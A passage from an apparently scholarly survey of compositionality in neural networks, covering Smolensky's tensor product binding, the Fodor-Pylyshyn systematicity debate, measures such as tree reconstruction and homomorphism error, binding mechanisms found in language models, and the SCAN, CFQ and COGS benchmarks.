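| Bind the eaten | [3 −3; 1 −1] | [1 −1; 2 −2] |
| Add the two grids | [4 −2; 3 1] | [4 2; 3 −1] |
| Multiply by the eater vector | (2, 4) | (6, 2) |
| Divide by 2 | (1, 2) = octopus | (3, 1) = fish |

Multiplying a grid by a role vector means multiplying the entries in each row by the matching entries of the vector and adding the results. For the top row of [4 −2; 3 1], this gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2. The last step divides by 2 because that is the product of the eater vector with itself. The eaten noun drops out because the two role vectors are at right angles, so their product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Multiplying the grid by the eaten vector and dividing by 2 recovers the eaten noun.

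The encoding satisfies Montague's condition if we treat activations as meanings. Suppose that the rule F joins two nouns with "ate" and that m assigns vectors to expressions. Then

m(F(a, b)) = m(a) ⊗ eater + m(b) ⊗ eaten.

The right side depends only on the vectors of the two nouns and the rule. "Octopus" also has the same vector in both sentences, whereas "John as lover" and "John as loved" had different vectors.

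The example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role. Smolensky represents sentences inside sentences by repeating the same method. A grid can fill a further role, and multiplying it by that role's vector produces a three-dimensional block of numbers. However, each additional level multiplies the number of neurons needed.

### What goes wrong when roles overlap

Recovery is this simple only if the role vectors are at right angles. Suppose that the eater vector is still (1, 1) but the eaten vector is (1, 0). "The octopus ate the fish" now has the grid

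[1 1; 2 2] + [3 0; 1 0] = [4 1; 3 2].

Multiplying by the eater vector and dividing by 2 gives (2.5, 2.5), which is the octopus plus half of the fish. This vector is as far from the octopus, (1, 2), as from the fish, (3, 1), so we can't tell from it which animal did the eating.

Smolensky gives a formula for this error. When we read out role i using its own vector, the filler of another role j intrudes with the relative weight

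(r_j · r_i) / (r_i · r_i),

where r_i and r_j are the role vectors and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding. In the example this is 1/2. The more similar two roles are, the more their fillers mix.

The readout vector (0, 1) removes the error because it gives 1 when multiplied by the eater vector and 0 when multiplied by the eaten vector. Multiplying the grid [4 1; 3 2] by (0, 1) gives (1, 2), the octopus. Smolensky proves that such readout vectors always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With only two numbers per role vector, at most two roles can be independent, so adding a role for the verb would require longer vectors. A network with more roles than can be independent can still store the structures, but the fillers begin to interfere with each other. Smolensky regards this gradual loss of accuracy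 as an advantage over a memory that stops working when it is full.

Even with perfect roles, adding grids can also make different sets of sentences indistinguishable. If a network adds the grids for "the octopus ate the fish" and "the shark ate the crab", the result is the same as for "the octopus ate the crab" and "the shark ate the fish". Both pairs contain the same four bindings, and the sum doesn't record which bindings belong together. Smolensky describes how to avoid the corresponding problem for pairs of letters by defining a letter's role by its neighbour instead of its position. The structures a network can distinguish therefore depend on how it divides them into roles, as well as on how many neurons it has.

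### Whether the constituents are really there

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin replied that Smolensky's constituents are not really present. When a Classical machine writes down a sentence about an octopus, the word "octopus" is on the tape and can affect what happens next. When a network holds the grid [4 −2; 3 1], only four levels of activity exist. The vector (1, 2) appears in our calculation but nowhere in the network. They argue that something absent can't cause anything, so such constituents can't explain why the network treats related sentences alike.

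The strength of this objection depends on what "present" means. If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid for "the octopus ate the fish" would be [1 3; 2 1]. Its first column would be the vector for the octopus and its second the vector for the fish, so each noun would have its own neurons, much like a word on a tape. The encoding with (1, 1) and (1, −1) contains the same information along different axes. Smolensky notes that if every unit in a network computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, localised and distributed versions of an encoding behave equivalently, with a few qualifications. They differ in how damage affects them and in what the usual learning methods can learn. Most networks contain non-linear units, which break the equivalence. Whether the constituents matter therefore depends partly on how the rest of the network processes the grid.

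An intervention can settle that question for a particular network. Let "crab" be (0, 3). To replace the octopus with the crab in [4 −2; 3 1], we subtract octopus ⊗ eater and add crab ⊗ eater, which gives [3 −3; 4 2]. All four numbers have changed, but the readout for the eaten animal still returns the fish, and the readout for the eater now returns the crab. If later layers use these readouts, changing the constituent changes the network's behaviour just as changing a word would. If only the four numbers were real causes, it would be hard to explain why the word "octopus" in a computer's memory is a cause, since all that exists there are electrical charges.

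Fodor and McLaughlin also require that systematicity follow from the laws that govern the architecture, so it isn't enough that a network can be systematic. According to Hadley, their argument rests on this general principle of nomological necessity, and he doubts that other connectionist systems of the time would satisfy it if Smolensky's didn't. Smolensky's method does not guarantee systematicity, since a designer could use tensor products for some sentences and unrelated vectors for the rest. But symbols don't guarantee it either, as the grammar that confines "John" to the subject position shows. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, also notes the objection that Classical architectures probably can't meet such a strong requirement.

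### Combining parts without keeping them

The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality in 1990. In concatenative compositionality, a complex representation contains its constituents, as a written sentence contains its words. In functional compositionality, a complex representation need not contain its constituents, but there must be reliable general procedures for building it from them and for recovering them from it.

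Numbers can illustrate the functional kind. Let the octopus have the code 1 and the fish the code 3. We encode a sentence by raising 2 to the code of the eater, raising 3 to the code of the eaten, and multiplying the results:

- "the octopus ate the fish" = 2¹ × 3³ = 54;
- "the fish ate the octopus" = 2³ × 3¹ = 24.

The numeral 54 contains neither a 1 nor a 3, but we can recover the eater by counting how many times 2 divides 54 (once) and the eaten by counting how many times 3 does (three times). Tensor products with independent roles are functionally compositional in the same sense. Van Gelder argued that networks can therefore have compositional representations without implementing a Classical language of thought, an inner system of sentence-like symbols.

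Some defenders of the language of thought replied that it never required concatenation. They care whether the system's operations respond to syntactic structure, and on this view a network with functional compositionality could have an unfamiliar kind of language of thought. Such a network would fall on the second horn of the dilemma, but "merely implementing a symbol system" would then cover much more than it seemed to.

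If a network had to unpack its representations before using them, functional compositionality would offer little that was new, because the vectors would only be a compressed way to store Classical structures. In 1990, David Chalmers tested whether a network could work on the compressed vectors themselves. He trained one network to compress sentences into vectors of fixed length and to recover the sentences from them. A second network learned to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for the corresponding passive one without decoding the words in between. It also worked on sentences left out of its own training. Chalmers concluded that distributed representations can support structure-sensitive operations in a way quite unlike the Classical approach.

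The octopus example shows how this is possible. Changing the sign of the second column turns [4 −2; 3 1] into [4 2; 3 −1], the grid for "the fish ate the octopus". The same change reverses the roles for any pair of nouns, because it turns the eater vector (1, 1) into the eaten vector (1, −1) and vice versa. The operation works without determining which animals are involved, whereas a Classical machine would normally find the two nouns, copy them and write them back in the opposite order.

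Chalmers's network learned its encoding instead of using a hand-designed one, so its success shows that training can produce such operations. But the sentences were simple and the vocabulary was small. The experiment also doesn't show what operation the second network performed, or whether it would have worked for more complicated sentences.

Neither side regarded these examples as decisive. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails, but maintains that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that quite a few models might meet the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they did.

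### Constituents and compositionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the dispute is about whether complex representations have meaningful constituents. This is a different question from whether they are compositional, though the dispute is often described as being about compositionality.

A system without constituents satisfies Montague's condition trivially. If every thought corresponds to a single node, no rule combines representations, so there is no equation to check. Yet Fodor and Pylyshyn reject this kind of network. Conversely, the "leap" language has constituents, since "leap twice" contains "leap" and "twice", but it is not compositional.

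The two questions are easy to confuse because Fodor and Pylyshyn use "compositionality" for a principle of their own. Their principle is that, insofar as a language is systematic, a word must make approximately the same semantic contribution to every expression that contains it. This presupposes that expressions have parts. It also requires the contributions to be similar, whereas Montague's condition allows the operation G to be any function of the meanings it receives. Fodor and Pylyshyn need the extra requirement to explain why "is a brown cow" entails "is brown". If "brown" contributed one property before a noun and another on its own, the inference would fail, even though some G might still compute the meaning of every phrase.

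Fodor and Pylyshyn do describe a homomorphism, but it relates expressions to brain states. In a footnote they require a map F from expressions to physical states such that

F[P & Q] = B(F[P], F[Q]),

where B is the physical relation that encodes "and". They add that the same relation, or one that works equivalently, must serve at every level of nesting. Smolensky's encoding satisfies an equation of this form too, with B as binding and adding. The equation therefore can't decide between him and his critics. They disagree about something it doesn't mention, namely whether F[P] has to exist inside F[P & Q] as a separate cause.

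Classical processing can even fail a version of the substitution test. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that a Classical machine responds to the form of its symbols, so exchanging two synonymous representations can change the course of its computation. The interpreter that makes an exception for "leap" is such a machine. Finding symbols with constituents inside a network would therefore not show that the network's computations depend only on what the symbols mean.

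### Behaviour and representation

Vegner and colleagues argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, but many recent researchers who say they are responding to it test only behaviour. A model that handles "the fish ate the octopus" after learning "the octopus ate the fish" shows behavioural systematicity. Representational systematicity concerns whether the model uses a common representation of the octopus in both sentences.

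Psychologists draw the same distinction. In one task, an animal sees a pair of objects and must choose another pair that matches it, such as two blue shapes to match two red ones. Researchers treated success as evidence that the animal understood "same" and "different". Michael Young and others then showed that some animals solved the task by responding to how varied a set of items was. Conversely, a child may understand something but fail a test of it because they are distracted or bored.

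Vegner and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- **Success on a test that has other solutions:** the result says little about representations, because the model may have used a shortcut.
- **Success on a test that really requires systematicity:** Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer systematic representations. Finding that the model had none would refute them, so researchers still need to look inside.
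- **Failure on such a test:** the model may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them, for instance because another part of the network interferes.

Hadley proposed three levels of systematicity in 1994 that help to judge what a test requires. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations of familiar words if each word appears in a position where it has appeared before. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can use a word in a position where that word has never appeared before. If "octopus" appeared in a model's training only as the eater, "the fish ate the octopus" is a test of strong systematicity. Tensor products would make this step easy because they can bind the vector for "octopus" to any role, but a trained network must also have learned to encode and read nouns in this general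 way.

The internal evidence that Vegner and colleagues review is mixed. In an experiment by Seijin Kobayashi and others, a transformer had to recombine hidden variables that governed a task. The researchers could read these variables out of its activations, but on new combinations the model failed and didn't use them. This is an example of the third situation, in which a representation exists but doesn't produce the behaviour. Other researchers found "binding vectors" that language models use to track which attribute belongs to which entity. But the subject and object couldn't swap places in that study's sentences, so it didn't test for systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

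### Four senses of systematicity

Queloz thinks that the systematicity challenge has lost much of its force as networks have improved, but that the debate obscured a more demanding challenge. He distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought". One important distinction is between thinking as an activity and the contents that people think. The contents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" might share their constituents, but it is a further claim that the process of thinking has matching parts. Queloz uses this distinction to resist the inference from systematic thought to a language of thought.

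Queloz's *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* describes a disagreement that affects the first premise of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Fodor regarded systematicity as an empirical discovery. He held that a mind that could grasp only one of the two thoughts about John and Mary is conceivable, but that none seems to exist. Semantic holists, who think that a concept gets its content partly from its connections with other concepts, regard systematicity as a condition for having thoughts at all. In an example adapted from Andy Clark, a robot says "The cat is on the mat" whenever it sees a cat on a mat and can say nothing else. We would hesitate to credit it with even that one thought. If the holists are right, we don't need inner symbols to explain why no thinker has only one of the thoughts about John and Mary, because we wouldn't count such a creature as having either. We would still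 need to explain how some physical systems meet the condition.

The holist Robert Brandom also denies that productivity requires compositionality. On his account, one can't compute the meaning of a complex thought from the meanings of its parts alone, because its relations to other thoughts also matter. But the meanings of all thoughts at one level of complexity may determine the meanings of all thoughts at the next. A finite thinker could then understand indefinitely many new thoughts even if Montague's equation didn't hold for each thought separately.

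The more demanding ideal concerns a whole body of thought. Queloz calls the structure within individual thoughts microsystematicity and the order among many thoughts macrosystematicity. The "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks that work towards a body of thought that is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on few principles. A language model could handle both sentences about the octopus and the fish correctly and still assert, in two answers about the same meal, that each animal ate the other. It could also justify each answer with a different principle. These would be failures of macrosystematicity, and finding constituents in the model's activations wouldn't rule them out. Queloz argues that how systematic a given model needs to be should depend on the reasons for wanting systematicity.

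### Where the dilemma stands

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, agree with Vegner and colleagues that good performance alone can't settle the dispute, and they survey work on the mechanisms behind that performance. Some transformers have learned to bind variables to values by using their activations as a kind of addressable memory. Others add the same "binding ID" vector to the activations for an entity and its attribute. Smolensky's method binds by multiplication instead of addition, but both methods keep the representation of a thing separate from a marker of what it belongs with.

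Such findings make it hard to maintain that networks have no structured representations, which weakens the first horn of the dilemma, at least for the tasks in question. Millière and Buckner leave the second horn open, because philosophers still disagree about whether these mechanisms amount to a Classical architecture. The answer depends partly on the dispute between van Gelder and his critics. Vectors formed by adding or multiplying their constituents don't qualify if a symbol system must contain its constituents as separate physical parts, but they might if it needs only operations that respond to structure.

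Millière and Buckner also point to a disagreement about what a network has to achieve. Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard is an idealised symbol system whose rules apply without exception. People make mistakes and have biases when they combine familiar words in new ways, so a network with occasional gaps might fall short of that standard and still model human behaviour well.

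## Measuring compositional structure in trained networks

The philosopher Gareth Evans described a toy language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker might know the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another might have learned the meanings of all 100 sentences one by one. Both would use the language the same way. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, use the example to show that a compositional analysis of a language doesn't tell us how its speakers process it. Evans saw two ways to tell such speakers apart. We could teach them a sentence with a new name and see whether they understand that name with other predicates, or we could look for the structure inside them.

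A network's internal workings are easier to examine than a person's because researchers can read and change every activation. Reading the activations can reveal a compositional structure, but researchers have to change them to show whether the network uses it.

### Distance from a compositional encoding

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a general measure called tree reconstruction error. The researcher supplies the grammatical structure of each input, an operation * that combines two vectors, and a distance δ between vectors. A program then searches for a vector η_w for each word w. Combining these vectors according to the grammar gives a predicted vector f̂ for every input:

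- f̂(w) = η_w for a single word;
- f̂(ab) = f̂(a) * f̂(b) for a phrase with the parts a and b.

If f(x) is the network's own vector for the input x, the error over n inputs is

TRE = min_η (1/n) Σ δ(f(x_i), f̂(x_i)).

Suppose each vector is a single number, * is addition, and a network encodes "jump twice" as 3, "jump thrice" as 5, "look twice" as 6 and "look thrice" as 8. The values jump = 1, look = 4, twice = 2 and thrice = 4 reproduce all four numbers, so the error is 0. If the network encoded "look thrice" as 12, these values would miss it by 4, for an average error of 1 across the four phrases, and no other values would give a lower average.

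An error of 0 means that the encoding is a homomorphism for the chosen operation. The choice of operation matters because, as Andreas points out, an unrestricted one can list the right result for every pair of parts. He states that this always works if each input has its own derivation. That guarantee also requires different inputs to have different vectors, as the "leap" language shows, in which "jump" and "leap" share a meaning.

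Large language models meet this extra requirement. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that transformer language models give different inputs different activations, and reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. Some operation therefore always achieves an error of 0 for these models, just as Zadrozny's tables make any language compositional. A low error is informative only if the operation is simple.

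Some encodings are also easier to approximate than others, whatever their structure. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) controls for this by dividing the error for the proposed parts by the error for randomly assigned parts. A ratio well below 1 shows that the proposed parts fit better than random ones.

Tree reconstruction error partly agrees with people's intuitions. Andreas computed it for the vectors of two-word phrases, with addition as the operation. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. The errors had a correlation of −0.34 with people's ratings of how compositional the phrases were.

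An encoding can have a low error without being useful. In another experiment, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks on a game in which one network describes two objects in an invented code and the other reconstructs them. Pairs with more compositional codes lost less performance on new objects, but they also tended to do worse overall. Many used trivial strategies, such as sending the same message every time, which satisfies Montague's condition perfectly. Pairs could also succeed without a low error. Two pairs with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 scored 0.61 and 0.59 on new objects.

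### Putting fitted tensor products back into the network

Computing tree reconstruction error doesn't change the network, so a low error can't show that later layers use the structure. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tested for such use in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to encode up to six digits as a list of 60 numbers and then reproduce the digits from the list.

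They approximated these lists with tensor products that bind each digit to a role, followed by one linear transformation. Then they fed the approximations to the decoder, the half of the network that produces the output, without retraining it. Substitution accuracy is the proportion of sequences for which the decoder still gives the right answer.

The researchers had to guess the roles in advance. A digit's role could be its position from the left, from the right, or both. As a control, they gave all digits the same role, which discards their order. They also trained networks on other tasks, such as reversing the digits, sorting them, or taking them alternately from the two ends.

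| Task | From the left | From the right | From both ends | Same role for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Alternate | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The results match what each task requires. A network that sorts digits can discard their original order, and roles that don't encode order described it almost as well as any other roles.

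Counting from both ends has an advantage because it allows 21 roles instead of 6. But 21 roles and 10 digits give only 210 possible bindings, and sums of these can represent over a million sequences, so the approximation can't just be a list of the network's encodings. It is close to a homomorphism with a simple, fixed operation.

None of the role schemes fitted networks that read the digits in both directions, though these networks also copied only 83% of sequences correctly. McCoy and colleagues then examined four networks that other researchers had trained to encode English sentences. A scheme that ignored word order approximated these encodings nearly as well as schemes with structured roles, possibly because the networks' training tasks depended little on word order.

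### Swapping single words

Hand-made roles also failed on a harder task. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Lake and Baroni's commands until it answered 98.47% of the test commands correctly. The best hand-made scheme, which defines a word's role by its neighbours, reached a substitution accuracy of only 44%.

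They therefore trained a second network to choose the roles. Substitution accuracy rose to 94.83% when this network had 50 role vectors and could blend them. It was 92.44% when each word had to have a single role.

Soulos and colleagues also swapped single words inside the encoding. To change "jump opposite left" to "jump around left", they subtracted the binding for "opposite", added the one for "around" and let the decoder continue. The output correctly changed from two left turns and a jump to alternating left turns and jumps. Accuracy stayed high even when they made several swaps in one command. This is stronger evidence than replacing the whole encoding gives, because each word's binding must have the right effect.

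However, the words don't contribute independently. In a command without "and" or "after", "opposite" has one role if the command ends in "twice" and another if it ends in "thrice". Swapping one word can therefore change the roles of others, so the researchers updated those roles too. They didn't swap "and" or "after", which affect many roles at once. This encoding only partly meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard that each word should contribute about the same thing everywhere.

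A network that chooses roles after reading the whole command could also encode a lot of information in its choices, even treating every command as a special case. But the network used only 16 roles, and Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that correctly predicted every choice for 98.7% of the commands. The commands contain 151,688 words in total, so the rules are a large simplification, though they are more complicated than a semanticist would like.

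The method requires a network that condenses the whole input into a single vector. Soulos and colleagues did not apply it to transformers because transformers keep a separate activation for each word.

### Homomorphism error

Homomorphism error, which An and Du (2026) introduced in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, applies to transformers. Tree reconstruction error searches for the vectors of the words and usually fixes the operation in advance. Homomorphism error takes the vectors from the network and learns the operation. If Φ(e) is the activation for an expression e at some layer, the error is the average of

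d(Φ(e1 ∘ e2), Φ(e1) ⋆ Φ(e2))

over many pairs of expressions. Here ∘ is combination in the grammar, ⋆ is the learned operation on activations and d is the mean squared difference. An and Du train a linear, a bilinear and a small neural-network version of ⋆ and average their errors. They calculate one error for modifiers such as "twice" and another for connectors such as "then".

An and Du trained small transformers on commands like Lake and Baroni's. In the main experiment, four-layer models learned from commands with up to two verbs and between 0 and 15 added meaningless words, such as "foo". The test commands had 5 to 12 verbs and no meaningless words. As the number of meaningless words in training increased, test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42% and the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. The connector error hardly changed.

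Quadratic and cubic curves relating the modifier error to accuracy across noise levels each accounted for 73% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.73). A workshop version, *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* (2026), calls the error a "strong predictor" of generalisation. But accuracy varies by only about five percentage points, and all of that variation comes from adding noise. Noise could raise the error and lower accuracy through separate mechanisms, in which case measuring the error would not improve a prediction of generalisation based on the amount of noise alone.

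Other changes give little further support. Varying the number of layers from 1 to 10 had almost no effect on error or accuracy. Models trained only on single-verb commands had higher modifier errors and lower accuracy than the rest, but they had never seen a connector, which would explain their lower accuracy anyway.

An and Du also added the modifier error to the quantity that training minimises:

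training loss = prediction error + λ × modifier error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the modifier error is an average over layers 2 and 4. The penalty reduced both the modifier error (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and the connector error (p = 0.001). It also improved test accuracy (p = 0.023), though An and Du describe the improvement as modest.

### What homomorphism error measures

These results depend on what counts as the activation for a phrase. An and Du define the activation for "jump twice" as the average of the activations at its two words:

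Φ(jump twice) = ½(h_jump + h_twice).

If ⋆ receives both activations, it can reproduce this average exactly by adding them and halving the result. This operation is linear and works for any network, including one with random weights, so the smallest possible error is 0 by definition, whether or not the network processes phrases compositionally.

The formulas differ on what ⋆ receives. The general definition gives it both parts, and so do the formulas for connectors and for the training penalty. In the formula for measuring the modifier error, it receives only the verb's activation. It then has to predict the part of the average that comes from "twice", and the smallest possible error is

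¼ × average of ‖h_twice − k(h_jump)‖²,

where k is the best prediction of h_twice from h_jump. For example, suppose that h_jump is always (2, 0), while h_twice is (0, 4) half the time and (0, 6) otherwise because of other words in the command. The phrase's activation is then (1, 2) or (1, 3). The best guess is (1, 2.5), which gives a squared error of 0.25.

With one input, the measure therefore shows how well the verb's activation predicts the activation at "twice", not whether the network repeats the right action. A network that ignored "twice" would score perfectly if its activation for the word never varied. Meaningless words in a prompt could make the activation at "twice" harder to predict, even in a network that handles the word correctly. An and Du leave the noise words out of the pairs they measure but take the pairs from the noisy training data, so the rise in the error may partly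 reflect the prompts rather than the network.

An and Du's reported errors are above 0, which fits the one-input version but could also mean that some versions of ⋆ couldn't represent an average or hadn't finished learning it. For four-layer models trained without noise on up to two verbs, they report errors of about 0.002 in one experiment and 0.005 to 0.007 in another. This difference is up to half as large as the rise they attribute to noise.

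The training penalty has a similar problem. Its version of ⋆ is a small neural network trained to output the average of the two activations it receives. This network can satisfy the penalty by learning to take averages, without any change in how the transformer works. The transformer can also reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations, since halving them all divides the squared error by four. Shrinking them would lower the connector error too, and An and Du interpret a drop in that error as a sign that better structure for modifiers had spread to connectors. The gain in accuracy may be real, but attributing it to compositional structure would require a comparison with a penalty that has the same side effects, such as one on randomly paired words.

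A more demanding test would compare the parts with an activation that the network computes for the phrase itself. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) makes this comparison for language models. It applies the same representation function to a phrase and to each of its two parts, then looks for the operation that best predicts the phrase's representation from those of the parts. The grammar determines where each phrase divides. The paper measures the distance between predicted and actual representations by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them and so doesn't change when the activations shrink.

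Even a well-defined error of this kind would only show that the structure can be decoded. The training penalty intervenes on the training of the whole network, but it doesn't test whether a particular activation affects the output as the proposed operation predicts.

### How language models bind entities to attributes

The best evidence from interventions on large language models concerns binding, the ability to keep track of which things belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

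Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds the same kind of tag to both members of a pair:

- activation at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b(first pair);
- activation at "France" = f′(France) + b′(first pair).

To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for a country with a tag that matches Alice's. Simple addition failed for the octopus and the fish, but it can work here because a transformer has a separate activation for each word.

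If the tags are separate from the names and countries, it should be possible to swap the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same with the names. The table shows how often a version of the LLaMA language model gave the original answer, after adjusting for its general preference for some answers.

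| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| The same changes with random vectors | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

After each of the first two exchanges, the model almost always gave the other person's answer. If the exchanges had merely damaged the activations, it might have answered at random and been right about half the time. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as the equations predict, and random vectors had almost no effect.

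The tags also worked when the researchers transferred them between tasks, and every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families used them. But in one question-answering task the models bound the items in another way, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding, so one operation doesn't account for every case of even this simple relation.

### Three ways to find the answer

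Longer lists reveal more variety in how models retrieve an item after binding it. Earlier work suggested that models find the relevant pair by its place in the list, for example by looking up the second pair. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this positional mechanism against two others. A lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

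In an ordinary run, all three lead to the same answer, so neither correct behaviour nor decoding alone would show which one the model uses. An interchange intervention can distinguish them. Suppose the base text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activation at the last word of the source into the base run, just before the model retrieves its answer.

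| Information that controls the answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second pair | jam |
| Lexical: the pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these: the base question | tea |

The researchers ran this test on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine used a mixture of the three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle of the list, it accounted for about 20% of answers in the smallest Gemma model, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the correct position.

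Which of the other mechanisms took over depended on the order of words within a group. If the answer came last, as "tea" does in "Tim loves tea", the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism. If the answer came first, as "Tim" does when the question is "Who loves tea?", the model relied mainly on the reflexive one. Transformers of this kind can pass information only forwards through the text, so the activation at "Tim", which the model processes before "tea", can't record what Tim loves.

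To check that the reflexive pointer wasn't just a copy of the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the base text. The model didn't output "cod" when they copied the activation from the layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. The earlier activation must therefore have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base text.

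They then built a formula that combines the mechanisms. If P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive information selects, the score of the item in group i is

w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R].

N is a bell curve centered on P, so nearby groups are likely too, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref depend on L and R, and the curve's width σ depends on P. The formula's predictions for the small Gemma model scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that always chose group P scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by one that treated all groups as equally likely.

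A mixture of mechanisms can satisfy Montague's condition, since the operation for a rule could be a weighted sum like this one. But the weights here depend on where a clause appears in the list, which is not part of the meaning of "Ann loves ale". A defender of compositionality could make each clause's meaning a function of its place in the text, much as semanticists treat the meaning of "the Queen of Holland" as a function of time. The description would then be compositional again, but more complicated than the simple rule it was meant to explain.

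The mixture also depends on the surrounding text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. A little filler barely changed the pattern, but more of it weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. After about 10,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words), positional information had almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first. They suggest that this may explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

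## What success and failure on new combinations show

Since 2018, researchers have built large benchmarks around Evans's idea of testing speakers on new combinations of words. These benchmarks measure only behaviour, so Vegner and colleagues' distinction between behaviour and representation applies to all of them. What we can infer about a model's internal structure from its score depends on which combinations were missing from training and what else could have produced the same answers.

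### Three benchmarks

Lake and Baroni's command language, SCAN, pairs commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" with action sequences such as LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best design got 99.8% right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy.

Two other ways of dividing the commands gave much worse results. In the first, the training commands needed at most 22 actions, the test commands needed 24 to 48, and the best score was 20.8%. This was partly because the network stopped too early. The same network reached 60.2% when the researchers forced it to produce the right number of actions. In the second, the training commands included "jump" only as a one-word command but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best score on test commands such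 as "jump twice" was 1.2%.

The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. The difference probably arises because LTURN appeared in many training sequences even without the phrase "turn left" ("walk left", for example, means LTURN WALK), whereas JUMP appeared only on its own. Yet one typical network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". A network that joined the action sequences of the two parts would not make this mistake.

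Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced hand-picked gaps with a calculated one. Their benchmark, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, each with a matching database query. "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, becomes

select count(\*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}.

They call the rules that generate the questions atoms and combinations of these rules compounds. If compound k has the relative frequency p_k in the training set and q_k in the test set, the compound divergence is

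D = 1 − Σ p_k^0.1 · q_k^0.9.

Because the exponent on p_k is small, D depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose two compounds have shares of 90% and 10% in training and 10% and 90% in the test. D is then only 0.15, but it rises to 0.87 if the second compound never occurs in training.

A program then searched for ways to divide the data into training and test sets that had the highest compound divergence while keeping each atom about equally frequent in both. Three network designs scored over 97% on random divisions but between 15% and 19% on the hardest ones. Compound divergence accounted for more than 80% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for at most 22%. The measure predicts how hard a test will be, but it doesn't identify which ability the networks lack, because the hardest divisions need not correspond to any particular linguistic difference.

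### New words and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, chose their gaps on linguistic grounds. The network has to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

\*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4),

where the numbers give the positions of the words, counting from 0. If "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training, the test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Small transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the new combinations.

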